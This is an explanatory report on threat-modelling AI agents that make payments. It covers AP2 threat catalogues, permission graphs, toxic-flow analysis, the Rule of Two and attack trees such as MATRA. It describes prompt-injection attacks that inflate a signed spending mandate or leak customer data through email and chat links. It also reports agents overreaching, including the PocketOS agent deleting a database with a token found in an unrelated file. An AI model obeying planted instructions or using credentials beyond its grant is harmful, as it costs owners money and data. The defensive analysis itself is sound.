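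The four possible actors are the user, the seller, the developers and operators, and an outside attacker. The user is included because a dishonest customer might deny a genuine purchase. The actors can intervene at eleven attack surfaces. Seven are participants or their systems, such as the shopping agent and the digital wallet. Two are channels, one for messages between agents and one for tool calls. The last two are stores of signed records and outside information.

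Aviv and colleagues give attackers six goals:

- making an unauthorised payment
- getting a valid signature on something the user didn't intend
- stretching a genuine authorisation, for instance by using it twice
- exposing private data
- denying a genuine purchase
- blocking a payment the user wanted

AP2 doesn't specify how companies connect their agents and tools, so the threats differ between systems. Aviv and colleagues identified five architectures, counting one as separate only if it exposed at least one threat that the others did not.

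| Architecture | How it works | What it adds to the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | One shopping agent deals with one seller's agent | This is the baseline |
| Separate tool servers | Each agent also has its own tools | A tool can mislead the agent that uses it |
| Multiple agents | Each side divides the work among several agents | One compromised agent can mislead the others |
| Marketplace | One marketplace deals with the shopper for many sellers | The real seller can stay hidden |
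| Shared tool server | Both sides use the same tools | One compromised server can influence both sides |

Eight of the catalogue's 48 threats rate as high on AIVSS, a severity score for AI systems, in at least one architecture. No complete public AP2 system was available, so the researchers built their own and demonstrated attacks that cover those eight. The attacks may not work unchanged on a commercial system. For most of the other 40 threats, the evidence is analysis of the protocol.

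In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50, but the agent ended up signing mandates for $80, and all the signatures were valid. The seller's terms described the higher limit as room for extra costs at checkout. A buyer-side agent should have objected, but a change to its prompt had relaxed its rule. A tool also returned a price range of up to $80 and didn't specify who should receive the money. The scenario assumes that the user, seeing no warning, would approve the higher limit.

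This attack goes further than the one Debi and colleagues used to show a gap in an earlier version of AP2. Theirs changed which product the agent ranked first, while this one raised the spending limit in the signed mandate. It also shows a limitation of lists, because the attack combined three catalogue entries and needed all three to work. An analyst who judged each entry separately could have underestimated the danger.

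All six goals are attackers' goals, but some of the threats can arise without an attacker. For example, a shopping agent may fill in a missing limit itself instead of asking the user, and produce a mandate that allows more than the user wanted.

### How much STRIDE-GPT found

Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE to a system description. They ran it once for each architecture and got 124 threat scenarios. A second model judged whether these scenarios covered each threat in the catalogue, and the researchers checked every match it proposed.

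| Family of threats | What goes wrong | In the catalogue | Fully or partly covered by STRIDE-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The mandate doesn't reflect what the user wants | 10 | 6 |
| Authority spoofing | AP2 credits an action to the wrong party | 9 | 8 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | AP2 relies on illegitimate software or services | 13 | 9 |
| State binding | An authorisation no longer matches the transaction | 9 | 6 |
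| Accountability | The records don't show who was responsible | 7 | 3 |
| Total | | 48 | 32 |

STRIDE covered 19 threats fully and 13 partly here, which is better than its critics might expect. It did best on authority spoofing, which closely matches one of its classes, and worst on accountability, even though repudiation is also one of its classes. But the families are small, and another run could give different results.

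Two outside annotators confirmed that the 16 missed threats were valid and distinct from those STRIDE-GPT covered. But they didn't search STRIDE-GPT's output for the missed threats, so the judging model may have overlooked some matches. On the other hand, the overlap may be inflated because the catalogue and STRIDE-GPT relied on the same description of AP2's stages and security properties.

All 124 scenarios matched something in the catalogue, so STRIDE-GPT added no new threats. This is weak evidence that the catalogue is complete. A stronger test would use several independent teams, because they might start from different descriptions of AP2.

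### What the AP2 scanner can detect

The researchers also built a scanner that looks for the catalogue's threats in a company's software. It first identifies the company's architecture and drops the threats that don't apply. One part then reads the code and settings. Another compares how the shopping agent, the seller and the payment companies interpret the same transaction, and a third can try attacks on a temporary copy of the system.

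On the researchers' own test system, the full scanner found 14 of 18 planted threats.

| Architecture | Threats planted | Threats found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tool servers | 5 | 4 |
| Multiple agents | 5 | 3 |
| Marketplace | 2 | 1 |
| Shared tool server | 6 | 6 |

The scanner missed four of the nine planted threats that involved semantic manipulation, in which the agent ends up with a mandate the user didn't intend. It found all nine of the other threats. AP2's signatures are also least able to stop semantic manipulation. The scanner missed one threat in the multi-agent system that it found in the marketplace and shared-server systems.

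A clean scan therefore can't show that an AP2 system is safe. The results also leave out false alarms, which would matter to a company deciding whether to use the scanner. Aviv and colleagues expect to get more realistic error rates once they can test public AP2 systems.

### Twelve routes from one layer to another

Mao and colleagues built a broader catalogue from 142 published sources on agents that handle money, including academic papers, protocol documents and industry reports. They found 37 through a database search and the other 105 by following references and choosing relevant documents.

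To find the routes, they compared the layers of an agent system in pairs and looked for harm that could pass from one to the other. They kept the routes with direct evidence and turned recurring routes that nobody had named into general categories, which left 12.

Two of the routes show why it helps to separate a bad decision from a bad payment. In the tool-to-reasoning route, a tool gives the agent false information that leads it to the wrong decision. In the tool-to-transaction route, the agent decides correctly, but a tool changes the payment afterwards. Either way, the invoice agent could send money to the wrong account, and the bank would see the same transfer. Checking the account number against a second source would help only if the original information was false. If a tool changed the number later, the firm would need to compare the payment sent with the one the agent chose.

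Mao and colleagues count these two routes among the four most immediate risks. The other two are prompt injection that triggers a transaction and a compromised software component that alters one.

For each of the 12 routes, the review lists at least one work as direct support, meaning a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment. Five routes have only one such work.

The review also seems to apply the label "direct" too loosely. For four routes, the titles of all the works labelled direct suggest that they aren't about attacks on agents. A paper on information retrieval for shopping chatbots is the only direct support for two routes, splitting payments to avoid money-laundering checks and exploiting gaps in regulation. The review also counts ToolEmu as direct support for the tool-to-transaction route, but ToolEmu tested incomplete requests from well-meaning users, not tools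 that alter payments. Some of these works may contain relevant material that their titles don't mention, but the list doesn't show that 12 attacks have been demonstrated.

Mao and colleagues themselves call three routes more speculative because they have less direct support:

- agents that judge deliveries collude to release money held in escrow
- a hidden backdoor in the model defeats a spending limit
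- a gap in regulation lets someone launder money

Later, the review describes only the backdoor and the regulatory gap as speculative. It counts two works directly on the escrow route, more than it counts for three of the routes it doesn't call speculative, so its warning doesn't match these counts very closely.

They also tested whether people would classify routes consistently. Two coders independently assigned a starting layer and a target layer to examples in a set of 30, but the researchers measured agreement only on the 17 examples that both had fully labelled. Cohen's kappa for the pair of layers was 0.871, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but the other 13 examples may have been the hardest to classify. Coders can also agree on which layers a route connects even if the route wouldn't work in practice.

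### Using a catalogue on a real system

A catalogue is most useful for prompting an analyst to check something they would otherwise have missed. An entry can help even if it doesn't match the incident exactly. Mao and colleagues, for example, list outdated memory as a weakness an attacker could exploit. No attacker was involved when Lobstar Wilde lost track of its balance, but someone who had read that entry might have asked what the agent would do if its notes didn't match its wallet balance.

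The number of entries in a catalogue is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. Aviv and colleagues treat several ways of getting hostile text to a shopping agent as one threat. Another analyst could list each separately, which would make the catalogue longer without making AP2 any riskier. These catalogues also lack the figures needed to estimate how often a threat causes a loss, such as how many agents are exposed to it and how many of those lose money.

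Companies may also mistake a catalogue for a complete checklist. In May 2026, OWASP matched its ten agent risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, a standard that auditors use to certify agents. Schneider highlights OWASP's caveat that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". A firm could meet every requirement matched to tool misuse and still have a tool that pays the wrong supplier. The mapping can also go out of date because the standard changes every quarter. Schneider found that the mapping still cites a requirement AIUC-1 has retired.

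For the small firm, the catalogue entry "identity and privilege abuse" is a reason to check which credentials the agent can use. If the agent has a single token that can only pay approved suppliers up to a fixed amount, the possible loss is limited. If it can also read a file containing an administrator's token, the firm could lose far more. The entry is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to examine the firm's files and permissions.

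## Permission analysis: working out what an agent can reach

Permission analysis starts with the tools and credentials an agent holds and works out which accounts and actions the agent could reach after several steps. A firm that only checks its invoice agent's settings will see the permissions it meant to grant, but not everything they give access to, such as an administrator's token in a folder the agent can read.

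### The permission graph

The analyst begins with a permission graph, which has a point for each identity, credential and resource, and a link for each right that connects them. In the invoice firm, one link runs from the agent to the shared folder, because the agent can read it. A second runs from the folder to the token inside, and a third from the token to the firm's bank account.

The standard calculation is short:

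1. List everything the agent holds at the start.
2. Add whatever the items on the list unlock.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

| Round | What the agent can newly reach | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The shared folder, and payments to approved suppliers up to a limit | The firm granted both |
| 1 | The administrator's token | A file in the folder contains it |
| 2 | Payments to anyone, without a limit | The token permits them |
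| 3 | Nothing | The calculation stops |

Some actions need two things at once, such as a token and a second person's approval. The calculation adds such an action only when both are on the list. The calculation always ends because a firm has a finite number of accounts and credentials, and each can join the list only once.

A permission graph needs to show an agent separately from its users. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a graph in which a user can have a link to her own calendar but not to a colleague's. An agent that serves both users has links to both calendars, so the graph shows where one user might reach the other's calendar through the agent.

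### How MulVAL traces a chain

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) automated this calculation for computer networks. The program takes in facts about a network, such as which machines have known flaws and which can communicate with each other, and applies 24 general rules. One rule is that someone who controls an account can read and change the files it owns. Each conclusion becomes a new fact that other rules can use. When the rules produce no new facts, MulVAL compares the results with a policy that lists who may access what, and reports every access the policy doesn't allow.

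In one simulated case, an outsider could at first do nothing except visit an organisation's public website. MulVAL found a route from there to users' project files:

1. A flaw in the web server lets the outsider take control of it.
2. The web server can communicate with the file server, which has a flaw of its own, so the outsider takes control of that too.
3. The workstations run programs stored on the file server, which the outsider can now alter.
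4. When a user runs an altered program, the outsider gains access to the workstation and the files on it.

Each of these connections had an ordinary purpose. The web server kept its pages on the file server, and the administrators stored programs there to avoid installing them on every machine. Someone reading the permissions one by one would find none that let an outsider open the project files. Ou and colleagues moved the web pages onto the web server and blocked connections from the outer part of the network to the inner part. When they ran MulVAL again, the violations were gone.

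The same analysis can show which flaws can be fixed later. On a real network with 700 users, a scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one led to a policy violation. The other three were useful only to someone who already had access to those machines, and the administrators trusted everyone who did.

MulVAL analysed a network of 1,000 machines in under four seconds on a desktop computer of the time. It is fast partly because it assumes that attackers never lose access they have gained, so it has to work out each fact only once. That assumption doesn't hold for spending, because a single-use card number stops working after one purchase and a budget runs out. An analysis that makes the same assumption can show which accounts an agent could reach, but it may overstate how much the agent could spend.

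An owner can also test a fix before making it. *VERA* (2026), which deals with agents that delegate work to one another, compares what agents can reach with and without a grant. The difference is what revoking the grant would remove. If the invoice firm has a copy of the administrator's token in a second folder that the agent can read, this comparison would show that the agent could still reach the token after the firm closed the first folder.

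### Permissions granted, used and needed

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise one email thread. The mail connector, the software that links the agent to the mailbox, grants it permission to read every message. The agent needs permission to read only that thread, and the permission it uses covers the messages it opens.

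The owner can check the settings for the permissions the agent has and the logs for those it has used, but has to judge which ones the task needs. Use is an unreliable measure of need. Removing every permission that the agent didn't use last month might remove the one it needs for the annual tax return, while keeping any that it used for no good reason.

Agents use permissions they don't need. *OverAct* (2026) found that models often called more tools than a request required, mostly to look up extra information on a closely related subject. The extra tools were largely the same across models. An extra look-up does little harm by itself, but it can bring in more text written by outsiders.

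*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing a skill, a package of instructions and sometimes code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of 600 requests, usually by choosing a skill with more privilege than necessary. When they had to choose tools for an assigned skill, they failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of 1,543 requests. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, didn't see the privilege levels and weren't told to keep privileges low. In the tool test, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as excessive, even one with little power.

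The actions a skill needs to take depend on the user's request, so they can't be fixed in advance for each skill. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. Their example is a skill that analyses a software project and sends the report to an outside address. Sending the report is fine if the user asked for that, but excessive if they only wanted a summary on their own computer.

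Even a fixed task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For about 30% of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft's table, at least two minimal sets were sufficient, and neither allowed everything the other did. The figure for Google was 3.2%. These percentages are based on the published tables, so they don't measure how often agents encounter the problem in practice.

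In one of Xu's examples, an agent needs to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. It could hold a permission that covers 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565. An owner who fears damage would choose the read-only permission, while one who fears leaks might prefer the one that covers fewer operations. Official ratings don't always help with such choices, as Microsoft gives its highest privilege rating to two permissions that would each suffice for the same task, though one reaches 355 functions and the other 11.

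Xu also asked six models to choose among ready-made permission sets. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal set, meaning one with no permissions the task didn't need. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was as good or better on all four of Xu's risk measures, so a minimal set can still be riskier than a different set.

### How much excess researchers have found

Several groups have tried to measure excess permissions on a large scale. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied servers that connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) searched MCP servers for tools that could help leak private data. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) collected the permissions that outside apps request in Microsoft 365. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers serverless cloud applications,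 which aren't agents but hold similar credentials.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 254 database servers for MCP | 81.5% request more than their code appears to use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers | 8.7% of tools and 27.2% of servers could play a part in a leak |
| Wu and colleagues | 68,312 agent skills | 9.6% take excessive actions |
| Longo and colleagues | More than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps | Only 1,069 disclose both their purpose and their permissions |
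| *Permissions on the Loose* | 789 serverless applications | 538,390 permissions granted and 1,896 needed |

Ma and colleagues got the 81.5% figure by comparing each server's setup instructions with its code. They sorted both into three classes: reading data, changing it, and administering the database. The instructions for 47 servers called for full administrative access, but the code for 31 of those servers only read and added records.

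This method can overstate or understate a server's excess permissions. Some servers run whatever query the agent writes, and because those queries don't appear in the code, a server may seem to need less access than it does. Owners can also ignore the instructions and create an account with narrower permissions, which makes the real excess smaller than the estimate. The method can understate the excess because its three classes are too broad to show smaller excesses, such as permission to change every table when the server needs to change only one.

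Ma and colleagues showed what excess permissions allow by giving an administrator's credential to a reporting tool that was meant only to read data. Misleading text led the tool to delete a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database accepted the command because the credential was valid. If several tools share one credential, the database can't tell them apart, so each tool has every permission that any of them needs.

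The figures for skills are backed by stronger evidence of excess. Wu and colleagues identified 8,328 suspicious skills, then ran them on sample tasks without the suspicious action to see whether the task still succeeded. They confirmed that 6,590 of the skills included an action the task didn't need.

Zhao and colleagues measured what tools can do, rather than whether their permissions are excessive. An email tool has to send messages, so its ability to send them is not excessive, even though it could complete a leak. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) also measured capabilities in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, and found that 1,438 of 2,562 MCP applications used network functions. These counts show how common such capabilities are, but the danger depends on which tools an owner connects to the same agent.

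Only 47.7% of the cloud applications had more permissions than they needed, so the cloud average is misleading. It looks the most extreme, with 682 permissions granted per application and 2.4 needed. Much of the granted total comes from wildcards, entries that grant every action of a certain type.

None of these studies measured how much money anyone lost through the extra permissions.

### Toxic flows

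A permission graph shows what an agent can reach, but an outsider also needs some way to influence the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore describes two graphs, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can go. A mailbox belongs in both because the agent may access it and it contains text from strangers. An agent with authority to pay an invoice shouldn't pay it solely because of a stranger's email.

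Invariant Labs (2025), a research group owned by the security company Snyk, announced a method called toxic flow analysis for finding dangerous combinations of tools. The software first maps the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It labels each tool by how far its content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send information out. It then finds and scores the sequences that could cause a security violation, such as reading a public web page, then opening private files, then sending an email.

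The labels matter because an agent could combine its tools in too many ways to test each one. The method can also draw on records of what agents do during use, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025).

*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) introduces a related technique for analyzing a single MCP server. A program reads the server's code and traces how outside text could reach a sensitive operation, or how private data could end up in the output. This can find a badly written server, but finding a harmful combination of well-written servers would require analyzing all the agent's tools.

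Invariant Labs announced its method without figures for missed flows or false alarms, and Snyk has an interest in promoting it. False alarms could be a serious problem because many useful agents read outside content, handle private data and send messages. A wrong label could also hide a real danger. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) called the method an emerging technique and listed it under "Assess".

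The announcement also focuses on stolen data. A payment can go to the wrong person without any private information leaking, so an analyst worried about money has to label payments and deletions as dangerous endings too.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes such actions. It advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session, until models can reliably resist prompt injection:

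- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent must have supervision from a person or through another reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline that browser code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta also drew on the "lethal trifecta", which the programmer Simon Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

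Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's version because his own covered only data theft. But he objected to a diagram that marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things as "safe". He argued that an agent with those two properties can still do harm, even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive systems in the rule include any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them could only make changes that matter little, such as in a closed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

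Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent, but it also gives almost any shopping agent all three properties, because such an agent reads sellers' pages, can use a payment method and places orders. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's private information. To comply, the assistant must ask a person to confirm every booking or deposit. The rule therefore relies on human approval when money moves, and Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

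Meta also states that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. In another of its examples, a coding agent works on live systems with little human intervention and reads only trusted data. This agent complies with the rule but could still delete a database by mistake, as happened at PocketOS.

Counting properties by session leaves another gap, because a planted instruction can survive in an agent's long-term notes into later sessions. A developer who applies the rule carefully would have to treat those notes as untrusted input.

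### What the analysis can miss

A permission graph will be incomplete if the person drawing it doesn't know about every permission. If Jer Crane had drawn one for PocketOS, it would have been wrong because he didn't know that his token could delete data. Longo and colleagues had trouble finding out what Microsoft 365 apps could do even when they were looking for it. They installed the same Wikipedia app through three official channels, and only one showed any information about its permissions. For many other apps, they could see the permissions only by installing the app in a test account, which their software did successfully for only 432 apps.

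Stray credentials are also easy to leave out of the graph. Ma and colleagues found passwords or complete database logins written into the code of 46 of their 254 servers, after excluding examples that couldn't work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) works out an agent's authorised reach by following delegations that begin with a user. This is a good way to decide what the agent should be able to do, but it misses any token the agent finds in a file, because nobody delegated that token. The analyst has to search the files the agent can read, add any credentials to the graph, and then search whatever those credentials open.

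The graph also goes out of date as tools change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that servers request more permissions as they gain features and keep those permissions after developers retire the features. Recalculating the graph is quick, but collecting the facts for it takes longer. MulVAL could analyse a small network in a fraction of a second, but scanning one machine took about four minutes, and administrators had to enter by hand which accounts belonged to whom.

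Some routes on the graph may not exist in practice. In the email example, software between the agent and the mailbox could pass on only the thread the user asked about. A graph based on the connector's permissions would still show the whole mailbox as reachable unless the analyst included that limit.

Other routes are possible but very unlikely. The calculation counts a payment as reachable whether it takes one careless tool call or five separate mistakes in the right order. For an agent with many connections, the result can be a long list of reachable payments, and the analyst can't tell which to deal with first without also estimating how likely each step is.

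## Attack trees: connecting the steps to a loss

A permission graph shows everything an agent could reach with what it holds. To build an attack tree, an analyst instead starts with one particular loss and works backward to the steps that could cause it. The analyst can then ignore reachable actions that don't contribute to that loss and record how difficult or likely each remaining step is.

### How a tree fits together

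In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explains the method with the example of a thief who wants to open a safe. The harmful outcome goes at the top of the diagram, as the root. The ways to achieve it go below: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or persuading the installer to fit it badly. Some of these divide further. To learn the combination, for example, the thief could find it written down or get it from someone who knows it. The analyst keeps dividing until every branch ends in a step that someone can judge directly.

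An attack tree joins steps with OR or AND. Under an OR, any one step is enough, as with the four ways into the safe. Under an AND, all of the steps have to happen. For example, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

A defender can stop an AND branch by blocking any one step, but has to block every alternative under an OR. The PocketOS deletion was an AND branch because it required the agent's decision, an overly broad token and immediate deletion by the host. Blocking any one of these would have prevented most of the disruption.

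Schneider, the reviewer of agent systems (not to be confused with Schneier), warns that a vague root, such as "attacker compromises the agent", makes the rest of the tree vague. Schneider recommends starting with a sentence that states who wants to do what, and what harm would follow. The "who" can be a rogue or hijacked agent. If nobody fits, Schneider considers the idea "usually not a threat, just a worry". That test works for attacks, but it would rule out many accidents, such as PocketOS's data loss, which nobody wanted.

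### How costs pass up the tree

Schneier's (1998) patent on the method, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, lists what each step in the safe example would cost the thief. The figures are made up to illustrate the calculation.

| Step | Joined by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | OR | $10,000 |
| 1. Learn the combination | OR | $20,000 |
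| 1.1 Find it written down | | $75,000 |
| 1.2 Get it from someone who knows | OR | $20,000 |
| 1.2.1 Bribe them | | $60,000 |
| 1.2.2 Blackmail them | | $100,000 |
| 1.2.3 Threaten them | | $20,000 |
| 1.2.4 Eavesdrop | AND | $60,000 |
| 1.2.4.1 Listen to the conversation | | $20,000 |
| 1.2.4.2 Get someone to say the combination | | $40,000 |
| 2. Pick the lock | | $30,000 |
| 3. Cut the safe open | | $10,000 |
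| 4. Persuade the installer to fit it badly | | $100,000 |

The analyst enters costs only for the steps at the ends of the branches and calculates the rest from the bottom up. An AND node costs the sum of its steps, so eavesdropping costs $60,000 ($20,000 plus $40,000). An OR node costs as much as its cheapest option, because the thief can choose. The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is to threaten them, which costs $20,000. Cutting the safe open costs only $10,000, so the value at the root is $10,000.

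The tree can also show what a defence would achieve. In the 1999 article, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Suppose the owner gives the person who knows the combination a raise, and the bribe now costs $80,000. The value at the root would rise by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats. The raise wouldn't affect a thief with cutting equipment.

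In his example of breaking into a safe, Schneier suggests ignoring attacks that cost more than the contents are worth. This advice is less helpful for agents, because an email with planted instructions costs almost nothing to send. Likelihood usually distinguishes an agent's loss paths better than cost does.

### From cost to likelihood

Attack trees can also cover accidents. In the patent, Schneier describes safety and reliability as "the security of a system with entropy as the attacker", where entropy means random failure. Nobody pays to cause an accident, so the analyst has to pass likelihoods up the tree instead of costs.

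For an AND, the patent multiplies the probabilities. If the thief has a 60% chance of listening in successfully and a 20% chance of getting someone to say the combination, eavesdropping has a 12% chance of working. This is correct only if the two steps are independent, meaning that success in one doesn't change the chance of the other.

For an OR, the patent adds the probabilities, again assuming independence, but independence isn't enough to justify adding. The patent gives picking the lock a 70% chance and cutting the safe open an 80% chance, which would add up to 150%. The correct method for independent steps is to subtract the chance that both fail from 100%. That chance is 30% × 20%, or 6%, so at least one step succeeds 94% of the time.

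That 94% assumes the thief tries both options. A thief who tries only the better one has an 80% chance of succeeding. Accidents are more like the first case because nobody selects one mistake for the agent to make, so each possible mistake adds to the chance that something goes wrong.

### MATRA's four stages

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts attack trees to AI agents, drawing on a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tries the method on an invented but realistic business, an online booking service run by a single developer with an OpenClaw agent as an assistant. The agent takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails and runs commands on the developer's computer. It can also change the live database, which the website, the payment software and the reporting dashboard share.

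The analyst works through four stages:

1. System analysis. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves and lists the assets. The booking business has seven, including the database, the agent's credentials and the customers, whom a hijacked agent could deceive.
2. Impact assessment. The analyst selects the likely sources of harm, here a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if each asset were no longer private, correct or available. A High rating means major disruption or heavy losses, with a slow or impossible recovery.
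3. Tree construction. Each serious outcome becomes the root of a tree. Below it are the objectives, which must all succeed, then the techniques that could achieve each objective, and finally the vectors, which are the specific ways to use a technique in this system. Threat catalogues suggest techniques, and the diagram helps the analyst find vectors.
4. Risk quantification. The analyst rates the likelihood of each vector, passes the ratings up the tree and combines the result with the impact.

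For the booking business, this produced nine outcomes, eight of them with a High impact.

### How MATRA calculates a score

Each attack vector gets two ratings, which are combined using a table. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the attack works despite existing controls.

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
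|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Within each objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood among the vectors, because an attacker will prefer the easiest. Across objectives, the analyst takes the lowest of those results, because the outcome requires all of them:

Likelihood = the minimum, across objectives, of the maximum likelihood within each objective

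Risk = likelihood × impact

Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, so the risk score runs from 1 to 9. Van hamme and colleagues classify a score of 9 as Very High, 6 as High, 3 or 4 as Moderate, 2 as Low and 1 as Very Low.

At an OR node, Schneier's cost rule and MATRA both use the attacker's best option. They differ at an AND node. Under Schneier's rule, every extra step makes the thief's attack more expensive, but MATRA gives a path that needs five Moderate steps the same likelihood as a path that needs one.

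### An accident: the cancelled bookings

One of the nine outcomes, IS8, is corrupted booking or invoice records. In the example, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so the command cancels every booking that old, including paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment software attempts refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

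The tree has two objectives, both required: the agent must write a faulty command, and the command must change the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the error as Moderate and execution as High, because the agent can write to the database and nobody has to approve its commands. The lower rating, Moderate, counts as 2 and the High impact counts as 3, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6.

They then give the agent a read-only database role, an account that can look up records but not change them.

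| | Full access | Read-only role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a faulty command | Moderate | Moderate |
| The command changes the data | High | Low |
| Overall likelihood | Moderate (2) | Low (1) |
| Impact | High (3) | High (3) |
| Risk | 6 | 3 |

The table for attacks doesn't apply here because an accident has no attacker whose skill the analyst could rate. The analyst instead uses an inherent likelihood, which is how probable the error is on its own. This likelihood caps the rating, because a lack of controls can't make the error more common than it already is. Nothing in the booking system prevents the agent from writing a faulty command, so the residual likelihood is High, but the rating stays at Moderate. The table for attacks would have combined Moderate and High into High, giving a risk of 9.

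The score of 6 also depends on which impact rating the analyst uses. The assessment rates accidental damage to the database's records as Moderate and deliberate damage as High. MATRA gives each outcome the highest rating from any source, so accidental damage is also scored as High. With the Moderate rating, the risk would be 4 with full access and 2 with the read-only role. The read-only role halves the risk under either rating, but an owner who deals only with High risks would act on a 6 and might not act on a 4.

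With the read-only role, the agent can no longer cancel any bookings, even those the developer wanted to cancel. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it. This would keep the agent useful, but they don't score this option.

The role may also be easier to bypass than the score suggests, because the agent's workspace contains a file with the live database's credentials. Unless the developer removes or replaces those credentials, the agent could use them when its own account lacks permission to run a command, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. An analyst would have to add that file to the tree before trusting the lower score.

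Different outcomes can require different controls even when they involve the same database. In IS5, an attacker gets the agent to run a query so demanding that the booking site and payments stop working. The risk scores 9, and a read-only role wouldn't help because the query only has to read data. Limiting each query's running time and estimated resource use, as well as the number of connections, reduces the risk to 3.

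### A leak that a sandbox doesn't stop

In IS6, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions that make the agent send out other customers' personal details and booking records. The attacker has to manipulate the agent and get the data out. Both objectives rate High, as does the impact, so the risk is 9.

One defence is a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. Van hamme and colleagues tested whether running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection would change the score, and it stayed at 9. The sandbox stops those commands from sending data to the internet, but data can still leave through the agent's email tool, which runs outside the sandbox. The agent's Telegram replies can also carry data out, through a web address that the app loads automatically.

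To lower the score to 3, the developer would also need to restrict whom the agent can email and remove suspicious web addresses from its replies. Adding only one of these measures to the sandbox would leave the score at 9, because the remaining channel would still rate High. The likelihood of manipulating the agent stays High in every case, since answering customers' emails is part of its job.

The same reasoning applies to an agent with several ways to pay. Taking away its saved card won't make an unwanted payment less likely if the agent can cause the same loss through a bank login.

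### Where the ratings come from

The likelihoods in MATRA are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues did not measure how often an agent leaves out a condition, and they attach no percentages to their grades. Two agents could both rate Moderate even if one gets one update in ten wrong and the other one in a thousand. The grades are coarse to avoid false precision. The analyst records a grade for every vector, so a colleague can see exactly where they disagree. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that attack tests and records of real use could improve the ratings.

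*ATAG* (2025), another method for agent applications, multiplies an agent's impact by its attack success rate, which an analyst can measure. But the rate depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts, so the analyst still has to decide which test resembles the real system. The rate also doesn't measure how often the agent will make a mistake when no one is attacking it.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, instead took ratings from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. They built trees for a healthcare assistant based on a language model and matched each step to a similar known flaw that already had a CVSS score. The CVSS exploitability formula multiplies four factors: how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has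 to do something.

The scores didn't separate the paths very well. Many paths scored 7.5, including attacks as different as planting instructions in a prompt and interfering with the software that assigns the assistant's tasks. Most of the attacks were possible over a network with little difficulty, and every goal had the same impact score. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore put more weight on how much a score falls when they add a defence than on the score itself.

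For the prompt injection path, they considered five ways an attacker could access the assistant's prompts. Defending against only one hardly helped, because the attacker could use another. Defending against all five cut the exploitability from 3.89 to 1.62. Adding safeguards where the assistant processes the prompt, including human approval, left it at 1.62, because their rule for an AND also takes the lowest value.

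They regard this as useful because it discourages spending on defences that don't lower the score. That seems risky for payments. If the strongest defence fails, a second one may be all that prevents the loss, but taking the lowest value leaves that second defence out of the score. Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step.

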